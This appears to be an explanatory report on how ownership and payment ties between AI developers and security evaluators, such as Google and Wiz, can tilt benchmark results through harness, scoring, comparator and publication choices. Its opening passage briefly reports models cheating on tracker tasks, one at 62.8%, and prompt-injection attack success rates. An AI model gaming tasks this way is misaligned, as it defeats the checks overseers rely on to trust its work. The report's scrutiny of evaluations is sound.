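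The tracker's first results do not consistently favor companies with business ties to Gray Swan. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating on tasks, at 0.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google DeepMind is also a customer, according to Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security*, but its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time. An Nvidia model did worst on prompt injection, with attackers succeeding in 94.3% of cases. Gray Swan was evidently willing to publish poor results for a client, Google DeepMind, and a partner, Nvidia. One set of results cannot rule out a smaller bias. iAfrica also quoted Kolter on the tracker without mentioning his role at OpenAI.

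Readers can also compare the public tracker with the launch coverage of Carbon, which reported that no attack in a Gray Swan benchmark had succeeded against it. On the tracker, attackers given up to 15 tries compromised Carbon 2.5% of the time and Argon 2.3%. The tests probably used different attacks or numbers of attempts, so both sets of figures may be right. Still, a buyer who saw only the launch figures might have thought Carbon was immune.

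Some paid evaluators limit their conflicts by contract and policy. Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, refuses any work where its pay depends on the result. It also takes no investments from organizations it evaluates, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer off that developer's evaluations. These rules remove the most obvious incentives, but an evaluator that follows them may still want to be hired again.

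### Ownership, payment and control

| Tester | Who owns it | Who pays | Who controls publication | What an unwelcome result could cost the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep and Chrome teams | Google | Google | Google | Goodwill inside the company |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | OpenAI and business customers | Customers for their own tests, OpenAI for Promptfoo's reports | Its owner's sales and goodwill |
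| Scale AI | Meta (49%, reportedly without votes) and other shareholders | Meta and other customers | Scale | Business from Meta |
| Irregular | Founders and investors | Developers | The developer, for system cards | Contracts, early access and mentions in system cards |
| Gray Swan, private tests | Founders and investors | Developers | The developer, for system cards | Contracts, early access and mentions in system cards |
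| Gray Swan, public tracker | Founders and investors | Gray Swan | Gray Swan | Private work from the developers it ranks |

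## How can an honest test still favour the owner's model?

Business ties between testers and developers can affect a result without anyone falsifying data. A security test involves many decisions, most with more than one defensible answer. An evaluator that wants one model to do well, or knows it better than the others, can choose the option that favours that model each time and have a good reason for every choice.

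| Choice | Option that would help the owner's model | Ordinary reason for taking it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Flaws of the kind the model finds easily | They resemble the evaluator's daily work |
| Harness | One built for the owner's model | Customers will use that harness |
| Effort and spending limits | Best settings for the owner's model, default settings for rivals | Staff know their own model's settings |
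| Guardrails | Off for the owner's model, on for rivals | Only a model's developer can switch them off |
| Comparators | Older or cheaper rivals | Newer rivals refuse the tasks or cost too much |
| Scoring rule | Best of several tries, with no penalty for false alarms | Users often try again |
| Earlier sight of the tasks | Trainers see scores while they develop the model | Early testing improves the product |
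| Publication | Only the results in which the model leads | Launch announcements are short |

### Tasks

Models have different strengths, so whoever picks the tasks has some influence over the ranking. Google said it prioritised fixing vulnerabilities over offensive skills when it developed Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. A benchmark made up mostly of repair tasks would probably suit that model, and an evaluator could defend the choice by saying that defenders need models that can fix vulnerabilities.

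Tasks that look alike can also rank models differently. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions in total. Within two pairs of similar tasks, the rankings barely agreed, with correlations of 0.29 and 0.24 (1 means the same order). Much of the disagreement arose because some tasks gave partial credit and others did not.

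Wiz draws its Arena challenges from its researchers' daily work, some of which they now do with Gemini 4 Argon. According to Help Net Security, Google says Argon found a critical vulnerability in hospital software that earlier frontier models had missed. If Wiz turned that flaw into a benchmark task, Gemini would be tested on something it had already found and older models had already missed. The benchmark would also leave out flaws that only a rival model can find, because Wiz wouldn't know about them. There is no evidence that Wiz has built tasks this way, but the risk grows for any evaluator that hunts for bugs with its owner's model.

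### Harness

The two sets of SWE-sweep scores from Google DeepMind, shown here with Claude Opus 5.5 included, contain one of the largest measured harness effects.

| Model | Provider's own harness | Mini-SWE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 39.0% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 8.3% | 11.6% |

The choice of harness can favour one model even if every score is accurate. Neon's score is 4.7 times Sol's with the providers' harnesses but only 1.1 times Sol's with Mini-SWE, where Sol also replaces Opus in second place.

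Sol did worse with OpenAI's harness than with a basic one, which is surprising because the other two models' scores roughly tripled with their providers' harnesses. OpenAI's harness may be badly suited to these tasks, but a mistake in setting it up would produce the same result.

Readers can also go wrong by comparing scores across launches. In its earlier table for Gemini 4 Carbon, Google gave one SWE-sweep score per model and didn't name the harness. Opus 5.5 scored 3.6% in that table, the same as its Mini-SWE score in Neon's table, so Google probably used Mini-SWE for every model in the Carbon table. Someone who compared Carbon's 9.6% with Neon's 39.0% would think Neon was four times better, but Neon's comparable score is probably 12.8%.

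Wiz reported a similar effect in security work. In its Arena, Google's Gemini CLI harness averaged 39.9% with Gemini models and 18.8% with other companies' models. Anthropic's Claude Code averaged 37.5% with Claude models and 28.5% with others. These averages cover different sets of models, so part of each gap may come from the models themselves. Still, an evaluator that ran every model in Gemini CLI would probably put Gemini's rivals at a disadvantage, and it could truthfully say that it used the same harness for every model.

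There is a good case for testing each model in its provider's own harness, because developers design the two to work together and many customers buy them together. A stripped-down harness could hide abilities that those customers would get. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* presents the higher SWE-sweep score as evidence of what Antigravity, Google's platform for coding agents, adds to the model. That is a fair claim about the combined product.

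A common harness separates the model from the software around it, so SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, runs all the models in one of its rankings through the same minimal harness. A company that plans to put a model inside its own product will not get the provider's harness, so the common score is more useful to it. Wiz is one example, since its Atlas system supplies its own harness. A developer that claims its *model* leads should therefore publish the score with a common harness, ideally one that no competitor in the test has built.

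Changing the harness affects some models more than others. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini tested models on 15 flaws that the maintainers of Fider, an open-source feedback app, had already fixed. Their company, Hacktron, sells AI security testing. GPT 5.5 scored 89% with Hacktron's harness and 49% with OpenAI's Codex, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46% with Hacktron's harness and 43% with Claude Code. GPT led Claude by 43 points when both used Hacktron's harness and by 6 when each used its developer's. The evidence is weak because GPT's 40-point gain came from finding 11 flaws instead of 7, and Hacktron benefits when its harness looks better.

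Smaller details of the setup can matter just as much. Berriche and colleagues found that one benchmark's script made Qwen3.6 stop at its first line break, before it had answered. Fixing this raised the model's score by 85.9 percentage points. An engineer who saw the owner's model score almost zero would look for a bug like this, but might accept a rival's low score without checking. Honest mistakes would then go uncorrected only where they helped the owner.

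Most of the effects in that audit were much smaller. Changing how a program extracted answers moved one score by 79.7 points, but the median change was 1.3 points. When Berriche and colleagues standardized the setup, nine of the ten models still moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. Most of these benchmarks consist of questions about security, so the exact figures may not apply to attacks on live websites.

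### Effort and spending limits

Many models have settings for how much they reason before answering. Neon has four, and its figures on Google's product page were not all measured at the same one. Its general intelligence score comes from the highest setting, but its 46.2% on the coding benchmark FrontierCode comes from the default. Using the default may have lowered Neon's score on FrontierCode, where it narrowly lost to Opus 5.5.

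*CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, argues that a score on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, "measures the budget as much as the model" unless the tester discloses the budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) examined this by using completed runs to calculate how each agent would have done if its money had run out earlier. Success on Cybench rose with spending, though by very different amounts. On BOTS v1, a defensive test that involves searching security logs, extra spending improved results little. Claude Opus 4.8 did best there with roughly a tenth of the tokens (the units of text that models process) that DeepSeek's models used.

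Giving every model the same token limit may not be fair, because some models reach it much more often than others. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes joint tests in which one model hit the limit in about 4% of its attempts at the Intercode benchmark and another in about 22%. More tokens would not necessarily have helped, since one of the models kept running out on Cybench but barely improved with a much larger allowance.

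*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) tested ten agents on ten hacking challenges and found that their average use ranged from 8.8 million to 58.1 million tokens per run. The best agent used fewer tokens than several weaker ones. The best token limit for a given model is therefore hard to guess without trying several. An evaluator owned by a developer may have had months to try different limits on that developer's model, but only days with a rival's.

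Giving models the same number of runs does not give them the same budget. Google's V8 test fixed the number of runs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber found 10 issues that no other model caught, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI to Find and Fix Software* (2026). Google markets the model as a cheap alternative to large ones, so a spending limit would probably have allowed it more runs than Claude Opus 4.6 and increased its lead. Fixing the number of runs may therefore have put Google's own model at a disadvantage.

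### Guardrails

A developer can switch off its own model's guardrails but needs a rival's permission to do the same with the rival's model. A comparison like Google's for Carbon, which ran without guardrails, is fair only if the rival models also ran without them, or if the tester makes the difference clear.

When a rival model refuses a task, the evaluator must decide how to count the refusal. Suppose the rival refuses 20 of 100 tasks and solves 64 of the other 80. It scores 64% if refusals count as failures and 80% if the evaluator leaves them out. If the owner's model solves 70 of the 100, it wins under the first rule and loses under the second. The 64% is closer to what an ordinary customer would get, while the 80% may be closer to the rival's underlying ability, unless the refused tasks were the hardest ones.

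Some refusals are hard to spot. In the Fider test, Opus 4.8 found only 6 of the 15 flaws, while the older Sonnet 4.6 found 11. Pedhapati and colleagues suspected that guardrails had quietly reduced Opus's performance, but they also thought it might have reasoned too much and dismissed real findings. An evaluator in a hurry could easily record a result like this as a lack of ability.

### Comparators

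A developer can easily improve its model's position in a ranking by leaving out the models above it. Google announced that Neon ranked third overall on an intelligence index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind larger and slower models. The table on Google's product page omits those models, so Neon comes first with a score of 61, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 and GPT-6.2 Sol at 57. Google has a reasonable defense, because buyers looking for a mid-priced model want to see others in the same class. The announcement also gives the true rank, although many people will see only the table.

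Comparing a model only with its predecessor leaves out rival models. In Wiz's penetration test, for example, Argon beat its predecessor, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber.

### Scoring rules

Counting the best of three tries, as Wiz did in its Arena, changes the gap between models as well as their scores. The following illustration has two models and assumes independent tries, so that a chance p of success on one try becomes 1 − (1 − p)³:

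| Score on a single try | Score on the best of three | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 40% | 65.7% and 78.4% | From 10 to 12.7 points |
| 60% and 70% | 93.6% and 97.3% | From 10 to 3.7 points |

The rule makes a lead look larger on hard tasks and smaller on easy ones, so it would benefit an owner whose model trails on easy tasks.

Scoring models on the best of several tries can reverse a ranking. If one model always solves the same 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 40% chance of solving any task on each try, the first leads by 60% to 40% on a single try but trails by 60% to 78.4% on the best of three. For the coding benchmark DeepSWE, Epoch AI charts the share of single tries that pass and keeps the best-of-four rate separately, so readers can see both.

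The evaluator also has to decide which attempts count. Epoch AI counts a timeout as a failure but leaves out errors by the model's provider. *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, leaves out trials that returned no score. Both policies are defensible, but an evaluator could change a slow model's score by switching between them.

The tester also chooses how to weight the results, which can change the ranking. Hacktron gave severe flaws more weight, which is sensible because they do more damage. GPT 5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 each found 11 flaws but scored 89% and 77% respectively, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found 9 and also scored 77%. A simple count would have put Sonnet level with GPT and ahead of Gemini. In Wiz's Arena, reading code for known kinds of flaw would make up 68% of the overall score if every challenge counted equally, but 20% if each of the five categories did.

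Even a program that checks for a correct answer follows rules that somebody wrote. *CT0* reports that the same output from one open model scored 4 out of 171 under a benchmark's original rule for finding the answer, and 9 out of 171 under a revised rule.

### Earlier sight of the tasks

A model can benefit from a benchmark without learning any of the answers, because its developer can use the scores to choose which version to release. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model that each find 60% of flaws on average, and its subsidiary tests all ten on 100 flaws. If the results are independent, the best of the ten will score about 67.5% on average, by luck alone. The developer can release that version and quote its score. Similar versions tend to find the same flaws, so the real gain would usually be smaller, but only the owner's model would receive it.

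Wiz gave Google "early feedback" on 3.5 Flash Cyber, so Wiz had tried at least one Gemini model by launch. Neither company appears to have said whether the people who train Gemini see Wiz's scores during development. Such feedback is one of the main benefits of owning a security firm, and Google has good reason to use it. But using it becomes a problem when Google also quotes scores from the same benchmark at launch.

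The usual solution is to divide the tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* suggests using 70 to 80% of them to adjust prompts and settings, and keeping the rest for the final test. It describes using the same tasks for both as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. An owned evaluator could similarly give the developer detailed feedback on one set of tasks and report public scores on another.

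### Choosing which results to publish

An evaluator can run every test fairly and still mislead the public by publishing only some of the results. If four equally good models are tested in five categories, and luck alone decides which one leads each category, the owner's model has a 75% chance of missing first place in any one category and a 24% chance of missing it in all five (0.75⁵). It therefore has a 76% chance of leading at least one category, and the owner could truthfully advertise that lead. With ten categories, the chance rises to 94%.

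Google changed which security benchmarks it reported between the launches of Carbon and Neon. The table for Carbon includes ExploitGym, a test of whether models can tell if a flaw is exploitable, on which Carbon scored 54.8% and GPT-6 Astra 42.4%. The table for Neon leaves out ExploitGym and adds WebExploitBench, where Neon has its largest security lead. In Neon's announcement, Google describes the model's ExploitGym result as "frontier-level" and says that Neon used half as many tokens as Carbon, but gives no score. Google may have had good reasons for the change, since Neon is a cheaper model and websites are a common target. It also published coding results in which Neon narrowly lost, which it would have left out if it wanted to show only wins.

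### Reading a claim about recall

Google's claim that Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber had "7.5-9.7% higher recall" than rivals could mean percentage points or a relative increase, and the difference matters most when recall is low. If a rival finds 20% of the flaws, Flash Cyber would find at least 27.5% under the first reading and at most 21.9% under the second. Google put a plus sign before the range, which suggests percentage points but doesn't prove it.

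A benchmark needs many flaws before such a lead is convincing. Suppose it has 100 known flaws, and the rival finds 60 while the owner's model finds 68. If the two results are independent samples, the standard error of the gap is √(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.68 × 0.32/100), or about 6.8 percentage points. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 8 points plus or minus 13, so the true difference could easily be zero. If the models still found 60% and 68% of the flaws, the benchmark would need about 275 flaws before the interval excluded zero. If Google meant a relative increase of 7.5%, the gap over the rival's 60% would be only 4.5 points, and the benchmark would need about 890 flaws.

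Testing both models on the same flaws can narrow this interval, because only the flaws that one model finds and the other misses affect the gap. Suppose the owner's model finds 10 flaws that the rival misses, and the rival finds 2 that the owner's model misses. The gap is still 8 points, but the interval shrinks to about 7 points on either side and excludes zero. If the numbers were 28 and 20, the gap would also be 8 points, but the interval would be about as wide as the original one. Wiz probably did test all the models on the same flaws, but a reader would need to know how often the models disagreed to judge the result.

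The false-alarm rate, which Google did not give, could also change which model a buyer prefers. Suppose the owner's model submits 400 reports to find its 68 flaws, while the rival submits 80 to find its 60. The owner's model has higher recall, but its users must check 332 false alarms, while the rival's users must check only 20. Many security teams would prefer the rival. Automatic checks can remove some false alarms, and a model that proves each flaw with a working attack should produce few.

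### Reading a claim about cost

Google also said Flash Cyber's cost was "2.3-5.2x lower", which presumably means it cost between 19% and 43% as much as the rivals. The ratio depends on whether the evaluator measures cost per test or per flaw found. If a full test costs $100 with the owner's model and $230 with the rival, the rival costs 2.3 times as much per test. If the owner's model finds 68 flaws and the rival finds 60, the rival costs 2.6 times as much per flaw. Neither ratio includes the staff time spent checking false alarms. At $50 each, the 332 false alarms in the example above would cost $16,600 to check, far more than running either model.

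A model with a higher price per token can still cost less per task if it uses fewer tokens. Neon costs $3 per million input tokens, while Carbon has a promotional price of $2. Google says that Neon costs 32% less per task at its default setting and, in another comparison, roughly 60% as much as Carbon. Artificial Analysis found a saving of about 17%, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. These figures probably reflect different tasks and effort settings, and all could be correct.

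Prices can also change soon after a test. Google described the price of the general-purpose Gemini 3.8 Flash as introductory when it launched the model alongside Flash Cyber. Search Engine Journal's *I Blind-Tested 3 Gemini Models On Real SEO Questions* estimates that running a chat assistant on 3.8 Flash will cost about twice as much in January 2027. If the price of Flash Cyber also doubled and its rivals' prices stayed the same, its cost advantage would fall from 2.3–5.2 times to about 1.2–2.6 times.

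## Does ownership or payment in fact shift results?

No published study appears to have measured whether a developer's subsidiary favors its owner's model in security tests, so the evidence is indirect. Researchers have compared AI developers' scores with outsiders' scores and found close agreement in some cases and large gaps in others. The strongest evidence that money changes results comes from drug trials and pollution audits.

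### Developers' scores and outsiders' scores

The most reassuring comparison uses GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The research institute Epoch AI tested eight leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found no statistically significant differences between its results and the published scores. For example, OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%.

This test could have missed a small bias because Epoch's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 percentage points. A developer could have inflated a single score by 3 points without Epoch detecting it. Seven of the eight published scores came from the developers, and six of those seven were higher than Epoch's. The average gap for the seven was 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1 point, so it could easily be due to chance. Developers are unlikely to have inflated their scores by much more than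 3 points on average.

Developers also have little opportunity to inflate a GPQA score, because the questions are public and anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. Outsiders cannot repeat Wiz's penetration tests, and those tests involve many more choices about how to run the model.

A much larger collection of results shows more disagreement. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered almost 102,000 published results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairings had scores from only one party. In 181 cases, several organizations had reported the same measurement, and in 94 of those their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. Scores differed by that much in only 7.2% of all pairings with more than one reporting party. The paper does not say whether developers' scores tended to be higher, and its threshold does not account for random variation. The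 figures therefore show that scores often conflict, but not that commercial interests are the cause.

Nobody appears to have made a comparison like Epoch's for security benchmarks, but OpenAI recently changed a security score it had already published. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived versions of the company's September announcement of GPT-6 Astra. The score for the older GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's in-house version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, had risen from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI said it might restore the lower figure because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy.

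That change made Astra's improvement over Sol look smaller, so a wish to promote Astra does not explain it. Other changes did help Astra. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI lowered the score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 from 87.8% to 78% and later raised it to 83%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the benchmark has 43 problems, two of them public. The three scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers on the 41 private problems, so the initial drop of almost 10 points amounts to four problems. OpenAI also raised two of Anthropic's scores on a healthcare benchmark. Overall, the changes look more like haste than a consistent effort to favor Astra.

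### The FrontierMath gap

OpenAI said in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath problems. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch, which runs the benchmark, tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%.

Differences in setup could explain the whole gap between OpenAI's 25% score for o3 and Epoch's lower one. BusinessGhana reported that Epoch had used a newer set of 290 problems, up from 180 in an earlier set. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested a prerelease version of o3, said that the public version was a different model and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. OpenAI had also published a lower score for o3 that matched Epoch's. The 25% was probably accurate for the system OpenAI tested, but customers never received that system.

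OpenAI had an additional interest in this benchmark because it had paid for it. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still finalizing. Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role, and it received that permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. According to Fortune (2025), Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized after an Epoch contractor complained online that the mathematicians contributing problems had not known of OpenAI's involvement.

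There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Epoch later published a score for o3 that was less than half the one OpenAI, its funder, had announced. Payment did not stop Epoch from publishing an unwelcome result, although Epoch had delayed disclosing the payment. An evaluator owned by the developer would find it harder to publish such a result, because the developer could overrule the decision.

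Results on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, more clearly separate the effect of the test setup from the effect of the tester's interest in the outcome. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 99.99%. Forlini reported that the ARC Prize Foundation, which created the benchmark, got 99.9% when it gave Astra a particularly powerful harness and 63% with its standard one.

| Model and benchmark | Developer's score | Outside score | Known difference in setup |
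|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond | 85.7% | 84.5% | None reported |
| o3 on FrontierMath | Just over 25% | About 10% | Model version, computing power and possibly problems |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, powerful harness | 99.99% | 99.9% | None reported |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 99.99% | 63% | Harness |

In these cases, developers and outsiders got similar results unless they had tested different things, so a large gap is a reason to check the setup before suspecting dishonesty. But the developer chose which setup to advertise, and in both cases with a large gap it chose the one with the higher score.

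### What private testing did to a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analyzed about 2 million of these comparisons and found that some developers had tested many versions of a model privately and published a score for only one. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

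Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. They scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, replied that each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so the difference was noise. That is correct, but a developer that can publish its best result benefits from that noise. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average.

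The true inflation was probably modest. Arena put it lower than Singh and colleagues did, at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it disappears as new users vote. Arena also objected that the larger gains in their simulations depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. Singh and colleagues reported those gains inconsistently, giving about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

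New votes gradually correct a lucky score on Chatbot Arena, but on a fixed benchmark such as Wiz's penetration test, it would remain until somebody tested the model on new tasks.

Singh and colleagues also tested what a developer could gain from seeing a leaderboard's data. They trained versions of a model with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. Increasing that data from zero to 70% of the training mix raised the model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result does not apply to its leaderboard. The result may apply better to a private security benchmark, which also has fixed tasks. There is no evidence that Wiz has given Google its tasks for training.

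This study examined privileged access to a leaderboard that no developer owned. The leaderboard measured which answers people like, which is very different from measuring how well a model finds flaws in websites. Several of the study's authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the developers they criticized, and they disclosed that Cohere had submitted its own models.

Meta denied that it had boosted Llama 4's launch scores by testing an internal version of the model, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini. Meta did this without a subsidiary, so a developer does not need to own a security firm to mislead people about a score.

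### Drug trials

Brundage and colleagues argue that letting companies evaluate their own work has "a checkered track record in many industries." Medicine has the largest body of evidence.

The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 other studies reported that the product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion.

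The sponsored studies assigned patients to treatments at random about as well as other studies did, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. Lundh and colleagues therefore concluded that standard checks of a study's quality, such as those for random assignment and blinding, do not catch the bias. Wiz's Arena could have the same problem, because its automatic scoring and isolated containers would not prevent a biased choice of tasks.

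The review cannot prove that sponsorship caused the whole difference, because companies may pay mainly for trials of products they already expect to work. Similarly, Google would probably cite a penetration test only for a model it expected to do well.

The effect may differ in size in AI. Regulators often require drug companies to register trials in advance and report certain outcomes, but nobody requires this of Wiz, so the bias in AI could be larger. But a program can check whether an exploit works, which leaves less to opinion than a doctor's judgment of whether a patient has improved.

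### Pollution audits in Gujarat

A randomized trial can show causation more directly. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants that tested whether different incentives would make the auditors more honest.

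About half of the plants kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, these auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particulates, but the repeated measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings wrongly showed that a plant complied. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

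This trial is the best evidence here that an evaluator's incentives can change what it reports, and the effect was very large. But the trial changed several incentives at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the central pool alone. The engineers' checks may have mattered as much as the source of the money.

The trial's findings apply better to paid outside evaluators such as Irregular, which a developer can choose and later drop, than to Wiz. Many of Gujarat's auditors reported false readings, and nothing suggests that Wiz has falsified anything. A plant that failed its audit also risked punishment by the regulator, while Google would only have to leave a sentence out of an announcement if a penetration test had mediocre results. But Google has more control over Wiz than any plant had over an auditor it hired.

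### Boeing's certification of its own aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to represent the regulator. This arrangement was in place when the FAA certified the 737 MAX. Two 737 MAX planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading.

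*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

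The case shows that inside knowledge may not reach the people who need it. Wiz's engineers have no duty to people who buy Gemini comparable to the representatives' formal duty to the regulator. One disaster cannot show how often this kind of delegation fails, however. The FAA also made mistakes, and aircraft certified under delegated authority had flown safely for decades.

### The case for owned evaluators

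The evidence so far could make owned evaluators look worse than they are, because without them a buyer would often have no separate test at all. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, describes internal auditors as having private interests, but also product-specific skill, internal access and directly available resources. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Only eight included any third-party evaluation, and only eight reran the competing models under one setup. Twenty-two copied at least some competitors' scores from elsewhere. Wiz ran all eight models in its Arena itself, so its comparison was better than most developers' comparisons.

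Early access is probably the best argument for ownership. A subsidiary can test a model while there is still time to fix it, and can ask the people who trained it why it failed. Outsiders may never see the version behind a developer's headline score, as happened with o3. But inside access has not made developers' reports more informative. Across 180 pairings of model and benchmark reported by both a developer and a third party, Reuel and colleagues found that developers supplied none of the basic settings needed to repeat the tests, while third parties supplied 16.6% of them on average. Both rates are poor, but an evaluator's access is of little use to a buyer if the evaluator doesn't share what it learns.

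Permission to test without guardrails is also valuable, because a determined attacker may get around a model's refusals and defenders need to know what the model could do without them. Ownership makes this permission easier to arrange, but Google can grant it to anyone it trusts, as it planned to do for chosen defenders with Argon. Google's ownership doesn't give Wiz the right to switch off the guardrails of Claude or GPT, so the permission helps Wiz more with studying Gemini than with ranking it against other models.

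Wiz's experience with real customers may be harder to replace. Four of the eight security benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited consist almost entirely of knowledge questions, which are a poor guide to whether a model can break into a website. They also ran an automated check on 998 questions whose official answers looked doubtful and found errors in 238. Professional penetration testers would probably write more realistic tasks and notice more of the mistakes. Realism doesn't make the choice of tasks neutral, though, and an outside security firm with its own customers could offer the same experience.

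Boeing had an enormous financial interest in a safe aircraft, but a launch deadline can seem more urgent than a loss that may never come. This weakens the last argument, which is that Wiz has a strong reason to compare models honestly for its own use because it would lose customers if it built its products on a weak one.

The argument also doesn't cover what Google publishes, because Wiz could build on Claude while Google advertised Gemini's best result. Wiz could fix this by naming the model Atlas uses at each stage. If Wiz were free to use any model and relied on Gemini to find flaws in its customers' code, that would be better evidence of Gemini's quality than an unexplained lead on a private benchmark.

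### What can be inferred without a direct study

Ownership probably makes published results more likely to favor the owner's model. Sponsorship tends to shift the results of drug studies in the sponsor's favor, and the Gujarat trial showed that changing evaluators' incentives can change their reports. In AI, the effect most likely comes from the choice of what to test and publish, since developers' scores have mostly matched outsiders' when both ran the same test.

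The size of the effect is unknown. The Cochrane figure of 27% describes how often studies favor a product, not how much they exaggerate its benefits, so it can't be used to reduce the lead Google claims for Flash Cyber. That lead may also be real.

Researchers could use the purchases of 2026 to measure the effect of ownership. Promptfoo's license lets anyone keep and run the version of its tool from before OpenAI bought the company. A researcher could test the same models with the old and new default settings and see whether OpenAI's models rank higher against their rivals with the new ones. A single change in the ranking would prove little, since attacks improve for ordinary reasons, but a steady rise for OpenAI's models over several releases would be hard to dismiss.

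## What do current rules and norms require to be disclosed?

Readers of a security test need to know about the tester's ties to the developer, such as ownership or payment, and about the test's method, including the tasks, comparators, harness and margin of error. A company can disclose one without the other. Wiz described the method of its Arena in detail without mentioning its sale to Google. Readers told only that Google owns Wiz would not know how many flaws Wiz's penetration testing benchmark contains.

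No binding rule in force in December 2026 clearly required Google to disclose both the test method and its tie to the evaluator for its September claim about Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Advertising law and scientific publishing have rules about such ties. The new AI laws deal with catastrophic risk, and most of the detailed advice on test methods is voluntary.

### Advertising rules in the United States

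The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, tells advertisers in its endorsement guides (16 CFR Part 255) to disclose any "material connection" between an endorser and a seller. This means a link that the audience would not expect and that could affect how much weight people give the endorsement. Such links include business relationships as well as payments, so ownership would almost certainly count.

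It is less clear whether a subsidiary is an endorser. The guides define an endorsement as an advertising message that consumers are likely to believe reflects the views or findings of someone other than the advertiser. Under this definition, the September result is an endorsement only for readers who think Wiz is an outside firm, and they are not told that Google owns it. Readers who already know will treat the result as Google's claim about its own product.

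The guides call for disclosure when a significant minority of the audience does not understand or expect the connection. Most security professionals have probably heard that Google bought Wiz, but other readers may not have. Google could make the connection clear by adding "which Google owns" after Wiz's name.

The FTC's guides explain how the agency interprets the FTC Act's ban on deceptive practices, but they are not law themselves. The agency would still have to prove that an announcement misled people about something important to them.

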